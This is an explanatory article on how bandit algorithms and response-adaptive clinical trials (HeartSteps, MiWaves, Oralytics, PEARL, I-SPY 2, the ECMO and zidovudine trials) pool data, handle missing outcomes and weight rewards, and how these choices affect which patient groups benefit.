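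A minimum assignment probability keeps the comparison going. If every patient has a fixed 20% chance of getting treatment 2, group B's comparison reaches 80% power after about 12,000 enrolments. By then, assigning treatment 2 to some of group A has lost that group about 220 successes, even though the comparison was settled for its members long before. Continuing the experiment in group B alone would lose far fewer successes, but a program can do this only if it can identify group B's members.

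### Letting the data decide how much to pool

Partial pooling usually takes the form of a *random-effects* model, which statisticians have long used for repeated measurements on the same people. Tomkins and colleagues write the model's weights for user i as

w_i = w_pop + u_i

Here w_pop describes the population and u_i is the user's personal deviation from it, the random effect. The model assumes that these deviations average zero, and their estimated spread determines how much it pools. In a simple case with one treatment effect to estimate, the result is approximately a weighted average:

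estimate = λ × (own data) + (1 − λ) × (population), with λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the spread of true effects between people or groups, and s is the standard error of the estimate from one person's or group's own data. The model pools fully if τ is zero and hardly at all if τ is very large. For any other value of τ, λ rises towards one as a person's or group's own data accumulate.

The assumed spread strongly affects how soon the model's estimate for group B changes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the population estimate stays at eight points in favour of treatment 1. If the model assumes a spread of 20 points, its average estimate for group B switches to favouring treatment 2 after about 20 of the group's patients. If it assumes five points, the switch takes about 320 of the group's patients, or 3,200 enrolments overall. Designers can rarely know the right spread in advance, so Tomkins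 and colleagues' program repeatedly re-estimates it from the data, choosing the value that makes the observed outcomes most probable.

Simulated trials based on HeartSteps data compared full pooling, partial pooling and separate models for each user. Each trial had 32 users, and each user had a 50% chance of being in either of two groups. A walking suggestion was the better option in 75% of situations for one group and 25% for the other, and the programs didn't know which group a user was in. Full pooling sent suggestions 49% of the time to the first group and 46% to the second, so it barely distinguished them. Partial pooling sent them 59% and 36% of the time, a clear improvement but still less than half of the ideal 50-point difference. Separate models sent them 65% and 49% of the time. Because the groups were about equal in size, the trials didn't test what happens to a small minority.

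Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed *reBandit* for MiWaves, an app to help people aged 18 to 25 reduce their cannabis use. Twice a day, reBandit decides whether to send a message. Its reward is a score from 0 to 3 for the user's engagement with the app. Like IntelligentPooling, reBandit has a population term and a personal deviation, and it learns the amount of pooling from the data. It also keeps the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80%.

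Ghosh and colleagues compared reBandit with full pooling in 15 simulated settings, with 500 trials of 120 users in each. The largest advantage for reBandit was in a setting where messages had minimal effect and users didn't tire of them. Users in that setting averaged 128.5 out of a possible 180 with reBandit and 127.8 with full pooling, which did no better than sending messages at random. In five settings reBandit scored lower than full pooling, by at most 0.05. These differences are tiny, but the test may understate the value of personalization. When Ghosh and colleagues strengthened the messages' effects, they made them non-negative for every simulated user, which they acknowledge reduced the differences between users.

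The real MiWaves trial ran in 2024 with 122 participants, each enrolled for 30 days (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*). All participants received the same intervention, so the trial can't show whether reBandit worked better for them than full pooling would have.

Models with random effects for individuals can also adapt slowly to users in a small group, which matters for equity. Suppose the two treatments in the 90/10 example are two kinds of message, and each user gets many of them. The true effects then have a spread of six points across users. Even if the model is given this exact figure, it needs about 220 decisions before its average estimate for a group B user favours the right message. At two decisions a day, that takes 110 days, much longer than MiWaves lasted. The model has to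 rely almost entirely on each user's own data to move its estimate away from the majority's average, because it has no term for what members of group B have in common. Tomkins and colleagues point out that their model ignores similarities between users, and say it is unclear how to measure similarity well.

### Starting from other people's data

A program that uses a Bayesian method, such as Thompson sampling, begins with a *prior*, its estimates before it has treated anyone. Designers often fit the prior to an earlier study, so a group missing from that study can start at a disadvantage even if the program later tracks that group's outcomes separately.

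Suppose an earlier trial enrolled only people like those in group A and gave each treatment to 100 of them, with 60 and 50 successes. The designer enters these results as the starting counts for group B. If the program assigns the two treatments equally often, its estimates for group B become equal once it has tried each treatment on 100 patients from that group, which takes about 2,000 enrolments. If the designer had counted each earlier patient as a tenth of a patient, 200 enrolments would have been enough. If the earlier trial had enrolled people like those in group B, the program would probably have favoured the right treatment from the start.

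Exploitation can make a bad prior permanent. A greedy program with these starting counts gives group B treatment 1, whose estimate falls from 60% towards its true rate of 45%. After about 200 patients from group B, the estimate reaches 50%, the starting estimate for treatment 2, and the program switches. If group B's true rates were instead 55% for treatment 1 and 65% for treatment 2, the estimate for treatment 1 would settle at 55%, and the program would probably never try treatment 2. A greedy program tends to correct a prior that overrates a treatment, because patients receive the treatment and do badly, but it may never collect the data needed to correct a prior that underrates one.

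*Data-pooling Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Healthcare Intervention* (2022) combines old and new data in a weighted average and treats choosing the weight as the core of the design. The old data may come from a rather different study. The data behind reBandit came from 42 users of an earlier app whose messages encouraged people to complete surveys rather than use less cannabis. Oralytics' designers had data on 32 users over 28 days from a study called ROBAS 2. But as *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) notes, ROBAS 2 had no data on what happened when the app sent a message, so it could help estimate ordinary brushing but not the messages' effect.

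### Oralytics: full pooling with real patients

The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program worked and what it learned. The program made two decisions a day about each participant for 70 days, using a form of Thompson sampling with full pooling. An engineering fault spoiled the records of seven people, leaving 72 for analysis.

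The model estimated the benefit of a prompt from the time of day, recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the participant had opened the app the day before. It used no demographic information. Two people with the same recent behaviour therefore had the same chance of a prompt, whatever their age or ethnicity, even if prompts worked for only one of them.

The trial also shows that real outcomes can overturn a prior. The model's prior was that a prompt would add about 53 seconds of brushing if the person had opened the app the day before, and nothing otherwise. It later learned that prompts were ineffective in the morning for people who had opened the app, already brushed well and had received several prompts, but effective in the evening for people who hadn't opened the app, brushed poorly and had received few. To check whether these patterns arose by chance, Trella and colleagues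 simulated the trial 500 times with participants for whom prompts had no benefit in the situation being tested. The real trial's estimates diverged from the simulated ones in both situations. They did not diverge in a third situation where the model had also appeared to learn successfully, so chance probably explains that pattern.

The team then used simulated versions of the 72 participants to compare full pooling with a separate model for each person. The scores below are average seconds of brushing per decision, including the many occasions when people didn't brush.

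| Method | Mean score (standard error) | 25th percentile of participants' scores (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 69.72 (0.05) | 43.05 (0.09) |
| No pooling | 69.38 (0.05) | 43.02 (0.09) |

Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile. The gain in the mean is too large to be chance variation between simulated runs, but it amounts to a third of a second of brushing. At the 25th percentile, the top of the lowest-scoring quarter of participants, there is no clear difference. The standard errors cover only the variation between 500 simulated repetitions, not the uncertainty from basing the simulation on just 72 people.

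The comparison also leaves out the kind of mismatch that harms group B in the 90/10 example. The researchers considered it nonsensical that a prompt could reduce a person's brushing on the occasion it was sent, so they designed the simulation to prevent this. As a result, some participants could benefit less than others, but none could need the opposite treatment.

The lowest scores also do not identify a demographic group. People who brush little may be of any age or ethnicity, and a minority group that the model serves badly may have scores across the whole range. Results by ethnicity would be useful, since racial and ethnic minorities are especially susceptible to poor oral health, largely because of barriers to dental care and insurance, according to *Developing Message Strategies to Engage Racial and Ethnic Minority Groups*.

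A clearer misfit in Oralytics was the timing of prompts. The app scheduled them by the same rule for everyone, using the brushing times that participants gave at the start. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,808 occasions when a participant both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the participant brushed first, so the prompt came too late to affect that brushing. People with irregular routines fared worst. *SigmaScheduling* (Gazi, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) found that for nearly a quarter of participants, the scheduled decision time came before 70% or fewer of their brushings. Late prompts could also bias a pooled model, because they make prompts look less effective than they would be if they arrived on time.

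Gullapalli and colleagues found that schedules adapting to each person's habits improved the timing overall, though not for everyone. The improvement had no clear or consistent association with age, gender, race or ethnicity. The analysis included only 69 participants, so it could easily have missed moderate differences between groups. It is also possible that the people a shared rule fits badly do not belong to any group that researchers usually record.

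Trella and colleagues did not report whether the prompts improved brushing, leaving that to the trial's primary analysis, to be published separately. The team's 2026 papers on monitoring and timing don't report it either.

A second Oralytics trial, this time with a control group, is under way. It plans to enrol 230 people and finish in September 2027, according to a copy of its registry entry, Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. Another copy, Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, gives the primary outcome as the change in adherence to recommended brushing over 19 weeks. It describes a reinforcement-learning system that adjusts the timing, frequency and content of prompts, but Gullapalli and colleagues report that the program sends each prompt with a fixed probability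 of 50% and adapts only the timing. Each participant has a personal model for the timing, with a prior from the first trial. The first 20 people to finish brushed within three hours after the scheduled time in 58.8% of cases, compared with 48.8% for the times they had supplied themselves.

Because the probability is fixed, the program can't send more prompts to the people who benefit most. But it also keeps comparing prompts with no prompts in a small group, even after the majority's results look clear.

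## How recruitment, missing data and the reward shape who benefits

A program can compare treatments within a small group only if the group's members use it and it receives data on their outcomes. The definition of the reward determines how much one person's improvement counts relative to another's. PEARL, a large Google trial, shows both effects. It tested whether a learning program could choose messages that get Fitbit users to walk more (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*).

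PEARL randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group got no study messages. The other three got one message a day for 60 days from the same library of about 155. Each message had one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and arrived at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. In the "random" group, the theme and time were random. In the "fixed" group, the odds depended on each person's answers to an initial survey, so people who found planning difficult got more messages about planning. In the learning group, a contextual bandit chose among the 12 combinations of theme and time. It was retrained every week on data pooled from the whole group.

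### From the invitation to the policy update

Google showed the invitation to a random sample of Fitbit users, on the app page where people look up their step counts. To join, they had to visit that page, click and consent. They also had to live in the United States, be aged 22 to 60, and report walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers had the money and digital skills to use a wearable device, and were probably more motivated than the general public.

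Requiring participants to own a device excludes some groups more than others. *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights* used data from All of Us, a large American health study. Participants with Fitbit data included a higher share of women, and a lower share of Black and Hispanic people, than the wider study. Those who received a Fitbit from the study were more often in the lowest income bracket, less often white, and walked less than those who already owned one. Free devices therefore seem to bring in people whom a trial like PEARL would miss. However, fewer of the participants who were given a Fitbit had at least a year of data, perhaps because they joined later. Whatever the reason, a rule that requires long records would exclude more of them.

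Eligibility rules can have similar effects. Some trials have excluded people because of their language or birthplace, according to *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials*. Others excluded people with additional illnesses that are more common in certain racial and ethnic groups. Even without a formal rule, an app with messages in only one language excludes people who can't read that language.

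People who join a study may still give the program little data to learn from. LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, uses a phone's location to detect when a participant arrives at a restaurant or grocery store, and then decides whether to send a reminder about salt. The designers expected only two to four such occasions a week. Someone who has groceries delivered would produce even fewer, however much salt they eat. Recruitment also affects the model itself, because the program includes terms for age and gender only if participants vary enough in them, as *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* explains. If a trial enrols very few men, its model may be unable to learn that men respond differently.

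Irregular use reduces a person's influence further. In a pooled model that counts each recorded day once, someone who wears a tracker for all 60 days has four times the weight of someone who wears it for 15.

PEARL enrolled 13,463 people and analysed 7,711. Of the others, 1,522 withdrew, and Lee and colleagues excluded 1,511 because their records were too sparse. The remaining 2,700 or so presumably failed the eligibility checks, for instance because their trackers showed more than 8,000 steps a day. The people analysed were 57.3% of those enrolled. The article reports 68.0%, which understates the losses by about 1,440 people. The same error was already in the trial's preprint, Lee, Hegde and colleagues' *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (2025).

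Participants stayed in the analysis only if they had at least seven days with 500 or more steps in the month before the trial and in each month of it. Lee and colleagues treated 500 steps as a sign that the person had worn the device. But somebody who can hardly walk may record fewer steps than that even while wearing it, so the rule may exclude some of the least mobile people.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the data were missing completely at random, meaning that the gaps were unrelated to participants' characteristics or outcomes. The test clearly rejected this, though it doesn't show which people were missing. The analysis kept 59% of the learning group but only 55% of the control group, a difference that chance would rarely produce. People who received no messages could guess that they were in the control group, and more of them withdrew. If the extra people kept in the learning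 group had changed their walking by 1,000 steps a day more than everyone else, they would have raised that group's average by about 63 steps, which gives a rough idea of the possible bias. Lee and colleagues also filled in the missing values statistically as a sensitivity analysis, but such methods usually assume that the recorded data explain who is missing.

### When missing outcomes favour the wrong treatment

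Exclusions after a trial affect the evidence. Outcomes that go missing during the trial also affect what the program does next.

Suppose a clinic sends reminder A through an app and reminder B by text message. Half of its patients are older and half are younger. In both groups, the share of patients who take their pill is ten percentage points higher after B than after A, but the program records whether a patient took the pill only if the patient reports it. Older patients rarely open the app, so only 20% of them report an outcome after A. The reporting rate is 80% for older patients after B and for younger patients after either reminder.

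| Reminder | Success in older patients | Success in younger patients | True average | Average of reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Most reports on reminder A come from younger patients, who do better on either reminder, so A looks better than B. A program that ignores the missing reports will eventually send A to nearly everyone, and more data will only strengthen this error. Both groups then miss ten more pills per 100 patients than they would with B.

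The ranking is wrong because reporting depends on both the group and the treatment. If older patients reported 20% of the time after either reminder, the averages would be 62% and 72%, both too high but in the right order. But younger patients would still supply four-fifths of the reports, so older patients would be a minority in a pooled model's data although they are half of the clinic's patients.

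Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, proved that any program that ignores the variable behind the missing data, here age, can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of patients. A program that records that variable can correct the error. It can average the outcomes within each age group and then weight these averages by the groups' true shares, which gives 50% for A and 60% for B. It can instead weight each reported outcome by one divided by the chance of receiving it, so that an older patient who reports after A counts five times. A third method combines the two and works if either the model of the outcomes or the model of the missing reports is right.

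All three methods need at least some reports from every group on every treatment, and none can replace the lost information. If a program learns separately about a group that reports only half of its outcomes, it must give about twice as many of that group's patients the inferior treatment before ruling that treatment out. Exploration can therefore place the greatest burden on the group that reports least.

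Knowing a patient's group may not be enough to account for missing data when the outcome affects whether patients report it. For example, people who start smoking again may stop answering questions from a quit-smoking app. In *Implementing response-adaptive designs when responses are missing*, Tackney and Villar (2025) simulated this problem with 1,622 participants and 10,000 runs of each scenario. They modelled the simulation on a real trial of two such apps.

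In one scenario, both apps helped 28% of users quit smoking. With the first app, 18% of failures and 5% of successes went unreported, and with the second, 12% and 3%. The reported success rates would then be about 31.1% and 30.0% on average. This small false difference led a form of Thompson sampling to send more people to the first app. Counting non-responders as smokers, a common check in smoking trials, changes the rates to 26.6% and 27.2%, and the algorithm then favoured the second app.

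With 14% of outcomes missing for one app and 11% for the other, close to the rates in the real trial, the simulated programs assigned patients almost as they would have with complete data. With 50% missing for one app and 2% for the other, several programs assigned more patients to one of two equally good apps. Programs that explore a lot tended to assign more patients to the app with more missing outcomes if they ignored the gaps, because that app continued to appear under-tested. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, had found that filling in missing outcomes from the average so far could help such programs. Tackney and Villar found that this could also go wrong when the two apps had very different rates of missing data, because the early averages are biased. But when one app was better, with a success rate of 28%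 compared with 21%, it still got most of the patients in every scenario they tried.

Tackney and Villar simulated patients without individual characteristics, so their results concern differences between treatments rather than between patient groups. They recommend that designers simulate unequal rates of missing data before a trial begins. Designers could also simulate rates that differ by age, language or income.

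Facts about the patient's situation can also be missing. LowSalt4Life 2 adds an "Unknown" category so the program can keep making decisions when a patient's phone doesn't supply, for example, the weather or current activity. But the program then treats everyone in that category alike with respect to the missing fact, whether the cause is an old phone or a privacy setting.

### How the reward weighs one person against another

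PEARL's program tried to increase the relative change in steps:

reward = (steps in the 24 hours after the message − usual steps) / usual steps

The usual number of steps came from the month before the trial, with separate figures for weekdays and weekends and for morning and afternoon messages. If someone who normally walks 2,000 steps a day adds 400, the reward is 0.20. If someone who normally walks 7,000 adds the same 400, the reward is 0.057. One extra step from the first person adds as much to the reward as 3.5 extra steps from the second.

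This can change which message the program chooses. Suppose it has to send both people the same message. Message X adds 300 steps for the person who walks 2,000 and 100 for the person who walks 7,000, while message Y adds 100 and 500. Y adds an average of 300 steps per person, compared with 200 for X. But the average relative change is 0.082 for X and 0.061 for Y, so X scores higher on PEARL's reward, and X does more for the less active person.

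The weighting would hardly matter if the program had a separate, accurate model for each person, because dividing all of one person's outcomes by the same number doesn't change which message is best for them. The weighting matters when people share a model, because fitting one person better can then mean fitting another worse. PEARL pooled its data but gave the model many personal details, including baseline steps, age, gender and education, so the weighting probably had some effect, though less than in the example.

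Relative rewards also magnify chance variation. If a shopping trip adds 2,000 steps to someone's day, that counts as a gain of 100% for a person who usually walks 2,000 steps and 29% for a person who usually walks about 7,000. The least active people may therefore have both the most influence on the model and the noisiest outcomes.

A reward that counts absolute gains is not neutral either, because it treats every step equally and so favours people who can add many. A designer who thinks extra steps do more good for inactive people has a reason to prefer relative change, but the ratio of 3.5 to 1 comes from the formula, not from any measurement of health. PEARL's main result was in absolute steps, so if the program achieved its goal by helping the least active most, the average gain would understate that success.

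Other programs reward engagement. LowSalt4Life 2 counts a decision as a success if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes. The designers chose this measure because phones can't detect whether someone picks low-salt food, and frequent questions would be a burden. They point out that the measure stops working for people who have already changed their habits. These people may choose well without opening the app, but the program records this as a failure and may then send them fewer reminders than would be useful. The designers accepted this partly because people tire of reminders. The same error would affect people who act on a notification but don't open the app because they find it hard to use.

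People who engage with health messages tend to be healthier already. In a 12-week test of a system that sent daily nudges to 84,764 app users, *NudgeRank* (2024) found that users who opened none walked an average of 2,491 steps a day, while those who opened three or more walked 4,445. The nudges can't explain most of this 78% difference, because users who received them walked only 6% more than a control group. A program rewarded for opened messages would get most of its reward from the more active users, and could increase that reward by learning what they like to open.

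Ratings can also be unreliable. In PEARL's exit survey, 159 of the 325 control participants who responded said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family, although they had never received any.

A reward can also fail to account for people who leave. PEARL's reward covered only the 24 hours after each message, and Lee and colleagues note that the program was therefore not rewarded for keeping people in the study. If a type of message raises steps today but annoys some users so much that they quit next week, the reward includes the extra steps but not the dropout.

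### What PEARL found, and for whom

The learning group increased its walking more than the other three groups. The 95% intervals in the table follow from the published standard errors.

| Learning group compared with | Extra steps a day, month 1 | Extra steps a day, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control (no messages) | 296 (140 to 452) | 210 (46 to 374) |
| Random messages | 218 (64 to 372) | 147 (−15 to 309) |
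| Fixed messages | 238 (86 to 391) | 135 (−25 to 295) |

The comparison with random messages is the best test of learning, because both groups got one message a day from the same library. The learning group's advantage was statistically significant in the first month but not in the second. Lee and colleagues had named four comparisons in month 2 as the trial's primary ones, and none was significant. The comparison with the control group was significant, but it was not one of the four. The intervals may also be somewhat too narrow, since the messages each person in the learning group received depended on other people's data.

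The fixed group did no better than the random group. Participants' comments suggest that this was partly because some messages wrongly assumed that people had sidewalks or stairs nearby. The fixed rule sent more messages about physical surroundings to people who reported that their surroundings were an obstacle, so the people with the fewest places to walk probably got the most unsuitable advice. A learning program can send such messages less often, but it can only replace them with messages already in its library.

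It is unclear how much PEARL's program explored, because the article describes epsilon in two contradictory ways. Lee and colleagues used an epsilon-greedy rule with an epsilon of 0.7 or 0.8, and they give the usual definition of epsilon as the probability of choosing at random. By that definition, 70–80% of the messages were random, and the combination that the model preferred went out only 27–36% of the time. But the article and its preprint also say that a lower epsilon leads to more exploration, which would be true only if epsilon were the probability of following the model. In that case, the preferred combination went out 73–82% of the time. The second reading is more plausible, because the first would make the learning group's messages quite similar to the random group's.

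The article also does not report whether the program worked better for some people than for others. It gives no effects by sex, age or baseline step count, and its list of appendices includes no such analysis. The table of participants' characteristics omits race, ethnicity and income.

Even a published result for men would be imprecise. Women made up 86.3% of the people analysed, which leaves about 260 others in the learning group and 235 in the control group. If their step counts varied as much as everyone else's, the margin of error on the first month's effect would be about 430 steps in either direction, which is larger than the effect of 296 steps. The program had more data on this group, because 260 people receive 15,600 messages in 60 days. It tried each of the 12 combinations at random on them between 260 and 1,040 times, depending on the meaning of epsilon. Lee and colleagues call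 for further analysis of people who walked very little before the trial, whom the reward weighted most heavily.

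## How response-adaptive clinical trials assign patients

A clinical trial that uses response-adaptive randomization can only improve the odds for patients who enrol later, whereas PEARL's program could send a better message tomorrow to someone who got a useless one today. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, think response-adaptive randomization was probably the first adaptive trial design of any kind. Statisticians still argue about it, and few clinical trials use it, although Thompson sampling is very popular elsewhere.

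### From equal odds to unequal ones

Suppose a trial of 400 patients compares treatments A and B. The first 100 patients get either treatment with equal probability, because adapting from the second patient on could change the probabilities in response to one or two lucky outcomes. Of the 50 patients on A, 20 recover, and of the 50 on B, 27 do. A program then calculates new assignment probabilities for the next block of patients and recalculates them after each block's outcomes are known. The trial ends when it reaches its planned size, or earlier if the results cross a preset limit, such as a 99% probability that one treatment is better.

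Under Thompson sampling, B's chance for the next patient equals the probability that B is the better treatment, which is 92% after these results. Thall and Wathen proposed a damped version. If P is the probability that B is better,

chance of B = P^c / (P^c + (1 − P)^c)

With c = 1 this is Thompson sampling, and with c = 0 it is a coin toss. Thall and Wathen suggested a c of 1/2, or one that rises from 0 to 1/2 in the course of the trial. Rosenberger and colleagues instead looked for the split that produces the fewest failures while keeping the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, at a given level. Their answer depends only on the success rates p_A and p_B:

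share of B = √p_B / (√p_A + √p_B)

The second column of the table shows each rule applied to the results above. The other columns come from Robertson and colleagues, who simulated 10,000 trials of 200 patients under each rule, with true success rates of 25% and 35%.

| Rule | Next patient's chance of B in the example | Average successes in 200 simulated patients | Simulated trials with over 20 more patients on the worse treatment |
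|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 50% | 60 | 6.9% |
| Rosenberger's target | 54% | 61 | 0.3% |
| Thall–Wathen, c rising to 1/2 | 58% | 63 | 3.8% |
| Thall–Wathen, c = 1/2 | 77% | 64 | 8.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 92% | 65 | 13.7% |

Giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 70 successes, so Thompson sampling achieved half of the possible gain on average. But in the unluckiest 2.5% of its trials, at least 191 of the 200 patients got the worse treatment.

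Thall and colleagues objected that response-adaptive randomization can put many more patients on the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues reply that coin tossing can do so too, and that the risk depends on the rule, the size of the trial and the difference between the treatments. With success rates of 25% and 45%, Thompson sampling produced this imbalance less often than coin tossing did. However, the safest rule in the table adapted so cautiously that it did little for the patients in the trial, gaining only one success per 200.

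### One set of odds or several

A program can use the same assignment odds for everyone or set them separately for each group. In the earlier pooling example, treatment 1 is ten points better for the majority, and treatment 2 is ten points better for the minority, who make up one patient in ten. After 200 patients are assigned with equal odds of each treatment, Thompson sampling on everyone's data would give the next minority patient the better treatment about 21% of the time on average. Using only the minority's 20 outcomes would raise this to about 62%. But if the minority responded as the majority does, its members would get the better treatment 84% of the time with shared odds and still 62% with separate odds.

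I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, groups patients by biomarker signature, a combination of measurable features of the tumour. A patient's odds of being assigned a drug depend on how probable it is that the drug works for tumours with the same signature. Robertson and colleagues consider these changing odds less central to the trial than its procedure for adding and removing treatments. Treatments "graduate" if they do well and are dropped if they do badly, which makes room for new ones. A drug can therefore succeed in I-SPY 2 because it works for one kind of tumour, even if it does little for the average patient.

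Patient groups defined by biomarkers may not match the groups that matter for equity. A trial could adapt well to each tumour type and still enrol hardly any older or poorer patients. Adapting by race would not be a simple remedy, since *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* warns that racial and ethnic categories are social concepts and don't reliably indicate genetic or clinical differences.

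Other designs adjust the odds to each participant. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for trials that look for the best dose of a new drug. The design starts with equal odds, then runs one Thompson sampler for each dose's benefits and another for its safety. It combines the two using a weight that the designers fix in advance. Every dose keeps a minimum assignment probability, and the analysis allows the trial to stop early. Kanrar and colleagues tested the design in simulations and on data based on a trial for alopecia areata, a disease that causes hair loss.

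Patients differ in how much risk they will accept, but the fixed weight is the same for all of them. In a survey cited by *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials*, older Americans were willing to accept a more than 30% risk of death or severe disability from stroke within a year for a drug that kept Alzheimer's disease from progressing beyond a mild stage. A trial that weighed safety heavily would rarely give them such a drug.

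### The newborns and the urn

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, bypassing the heart and lungs. By 1985, several centres had reported that at least 80% of newborns with a severe lung condition survived with ECMO. Doctors believed that at least 80% of such infants died under conventional care, but the reports included no control groups treated at the same time.

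Robert Bartlett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted to compare two treatments properly, but they had strong ethical concerns about continuing to randomize infants once one treatment was clearly doing better. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes how they drew each assignment from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. After each draw, they put the ball back and added another, for the same treatment if the infant survived or for the other treatment if the infant died.

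The first infant got ECMO and survived, which made the odds two to one that the next infant would get ECMO. The second infant nevertheless got conventional care and died. The next eight all got ECMO and survived. By the tenth infant, the chance of conventional care was one in eleven. Two more infants got ECMO after the planned ten and survived. The trial ended with eleven survivors on ECMO and one death on conventional care, and the infant who died had been the most severely ill in the study.

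Such a lopsided result was quite likely from the start. If every infant on ECMO survives and every infant on conventional care dies, each outcome adds a ball for ECMO. The chance of conventional care is then 1/2 for the first infant, 1/3 for the second, and so on. On average, two of the ten infants get conventional care, and the chance that no more than one does is 36%. The design could produce a useful comparison only if ECMO was much less effective than its supporters believed.

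Bartlett's team designed the trial to select the better treatment, and with ten infants, it had at least a 95% chance of doing so if the survival rates differed by 40 percentage points or more. But Ware and a colleague pointed out that the same procedure would have selected ECMO half of the time if the treatments had been equally good. Another centre reported that all 15 of its infants had survived with a modified form of conventional ventilation.

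Ware and his colleagues in Boston concluded that the evidence didn't justify routine use of ECMO, and began a second trial in 1986. They assigned infants to ECMO or conventional care with equal probability until four had died in one group, and then gave all later infants the other treatment. Of the first 19 infants, ten got conventional care and four of them died, while all nine on ECMO survived. The next 20 infants got ECMO, and 19 survived.

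Some of Ware's colleagues thought he should have kept randomizing after the fourth death, since the trial's second phase had no control group. In a comment published with Ware's article, the statistician Donald Berry argued instead that there was already enough evidence for ECMO and that it was unethical to give any infant conventional care. Ware replied to his colleagues that, even starting from a neutral position and ignoring earlier experience, the results from the 19 randomized infants left only a 1% probability that ECMO was the worse treatment. Berry's argument relied on past death rates, which did not predict the trial's results in Boston well. Eleven of 13 earlier patients with the severe form had died there, but only four of the ten infants in the trial's conventional group died.

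A British trial enrolled 185 infants from 1993 to 1995, and its report, *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), still described ECMO's value for newborns as controversial. According to Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)*, 68% of infants survived with ECMO and 41% with conventional care. If about half of the infants got conventional care, roughly 25 more died than would have if all had gotten ECMO. The earlier Michigan trial had almost no control group, which helped its few infants but meant that the evidence had to come from later ones, though a more balanced trial might not have settled the question either.

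### Zidovudine and the placebo group

The ECMO trial in Michigan adapted too quickly to convince other doctors. The standard example of the opposite problem is a trial of zidovudine, an early HIV drug, which kept each woman's odds of receiving the drug equal throughout. *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1 with zidovudine* (1994) reports the trial, which compared the drug with a placebo in women with HIV who were 14 to 34 weeks pregnant. At the interim analysis published by the National Library of Medicine, 13 babies in the zidovudine group and 40 in the placebo group had HIV. The estimated transmission rates were 8.3% and 25.5%, a difference that would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials if the drug had no effect. The trial's monitoring board then offered zidovudine to all the women, according to the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine.

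*Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* gives higher totals, with 16 infected newborns among 239 births or pregnancies assigned to zidovudine and 52 among 238 assigned to placebo. It also cites a later estimate that a suitable adaptive design could have spared 11 newborns from infection without much loss of efficiency.

At those rates, preventing 11 infections would have required moving about 73 women from placebo to zidovudine, so that about 65% of the women got the drug. Giving the drug to every woman would have prevented about 36 infections. The adaptive design would have prevented less than a third as many because it too would have needed a placebo group to find out that the drug worked.

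The timing of the results makes even this estimate uncertain. A woman could enrol 26 weeks before her due date, and some infections took up to 24 weeks after birth to show up in tests. For some assignments, the outcome would therefore not have been available to an adaptive program for almost a year.

A trial that assigns patients with equal odds can also respond to its results by stopping early. The women who were still pregnant when the monitoring board acted could benefit from its decision, though babies already infected could not. In 2020, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases offered remdesivir to the placebo patients in a COVID-19 trial after an interim analysis found that patients on the drug recovered 31% faster. Critics sharply attacked that decision. An adaptive trial should therefore be compared with an equal-odds trial that can stop early, and its possible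 advantage is smaller in that comparison than against a trial that always runs to the end.

### Early and late patients

Later patients usually have a higher chance of being assigned the better treatment, so groups that enrol at different times have different chances of getting it, even if the program has no data on group membership.

Suppose two treatments succeed in 50% and 60% of patients. A trial assigns its first 100 patients to either treatment with equal probability, then uses Thompson sampling, which gives the better treatment to about 76% of the next 100 on average. Rural hospitals join late, so they supply 20 of the first 100 patients and 80 of the second 100, and city hospitals supply the rest. Overall, 55% of city patients and 71% of rural patients get the better treatment. This 16-point difference leads to about 1.6 fewer successes per 100 city patients than per 100 rural patients.

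Something similar happened in Boston, where the trial switched abruptly to ECMO. Infants born at other hospitals made up nine of the first 19 patients and 15 of the last 20, so 79% of them got ECMO over the whole trial, compared with 67% of the infants born at the trial's own hospitals. The infants born elsewhere may also have needed ECMO more. Of the five who received conventional care, four died, and these were the only deaths on conventional care, although the numbers are too small to prove much.

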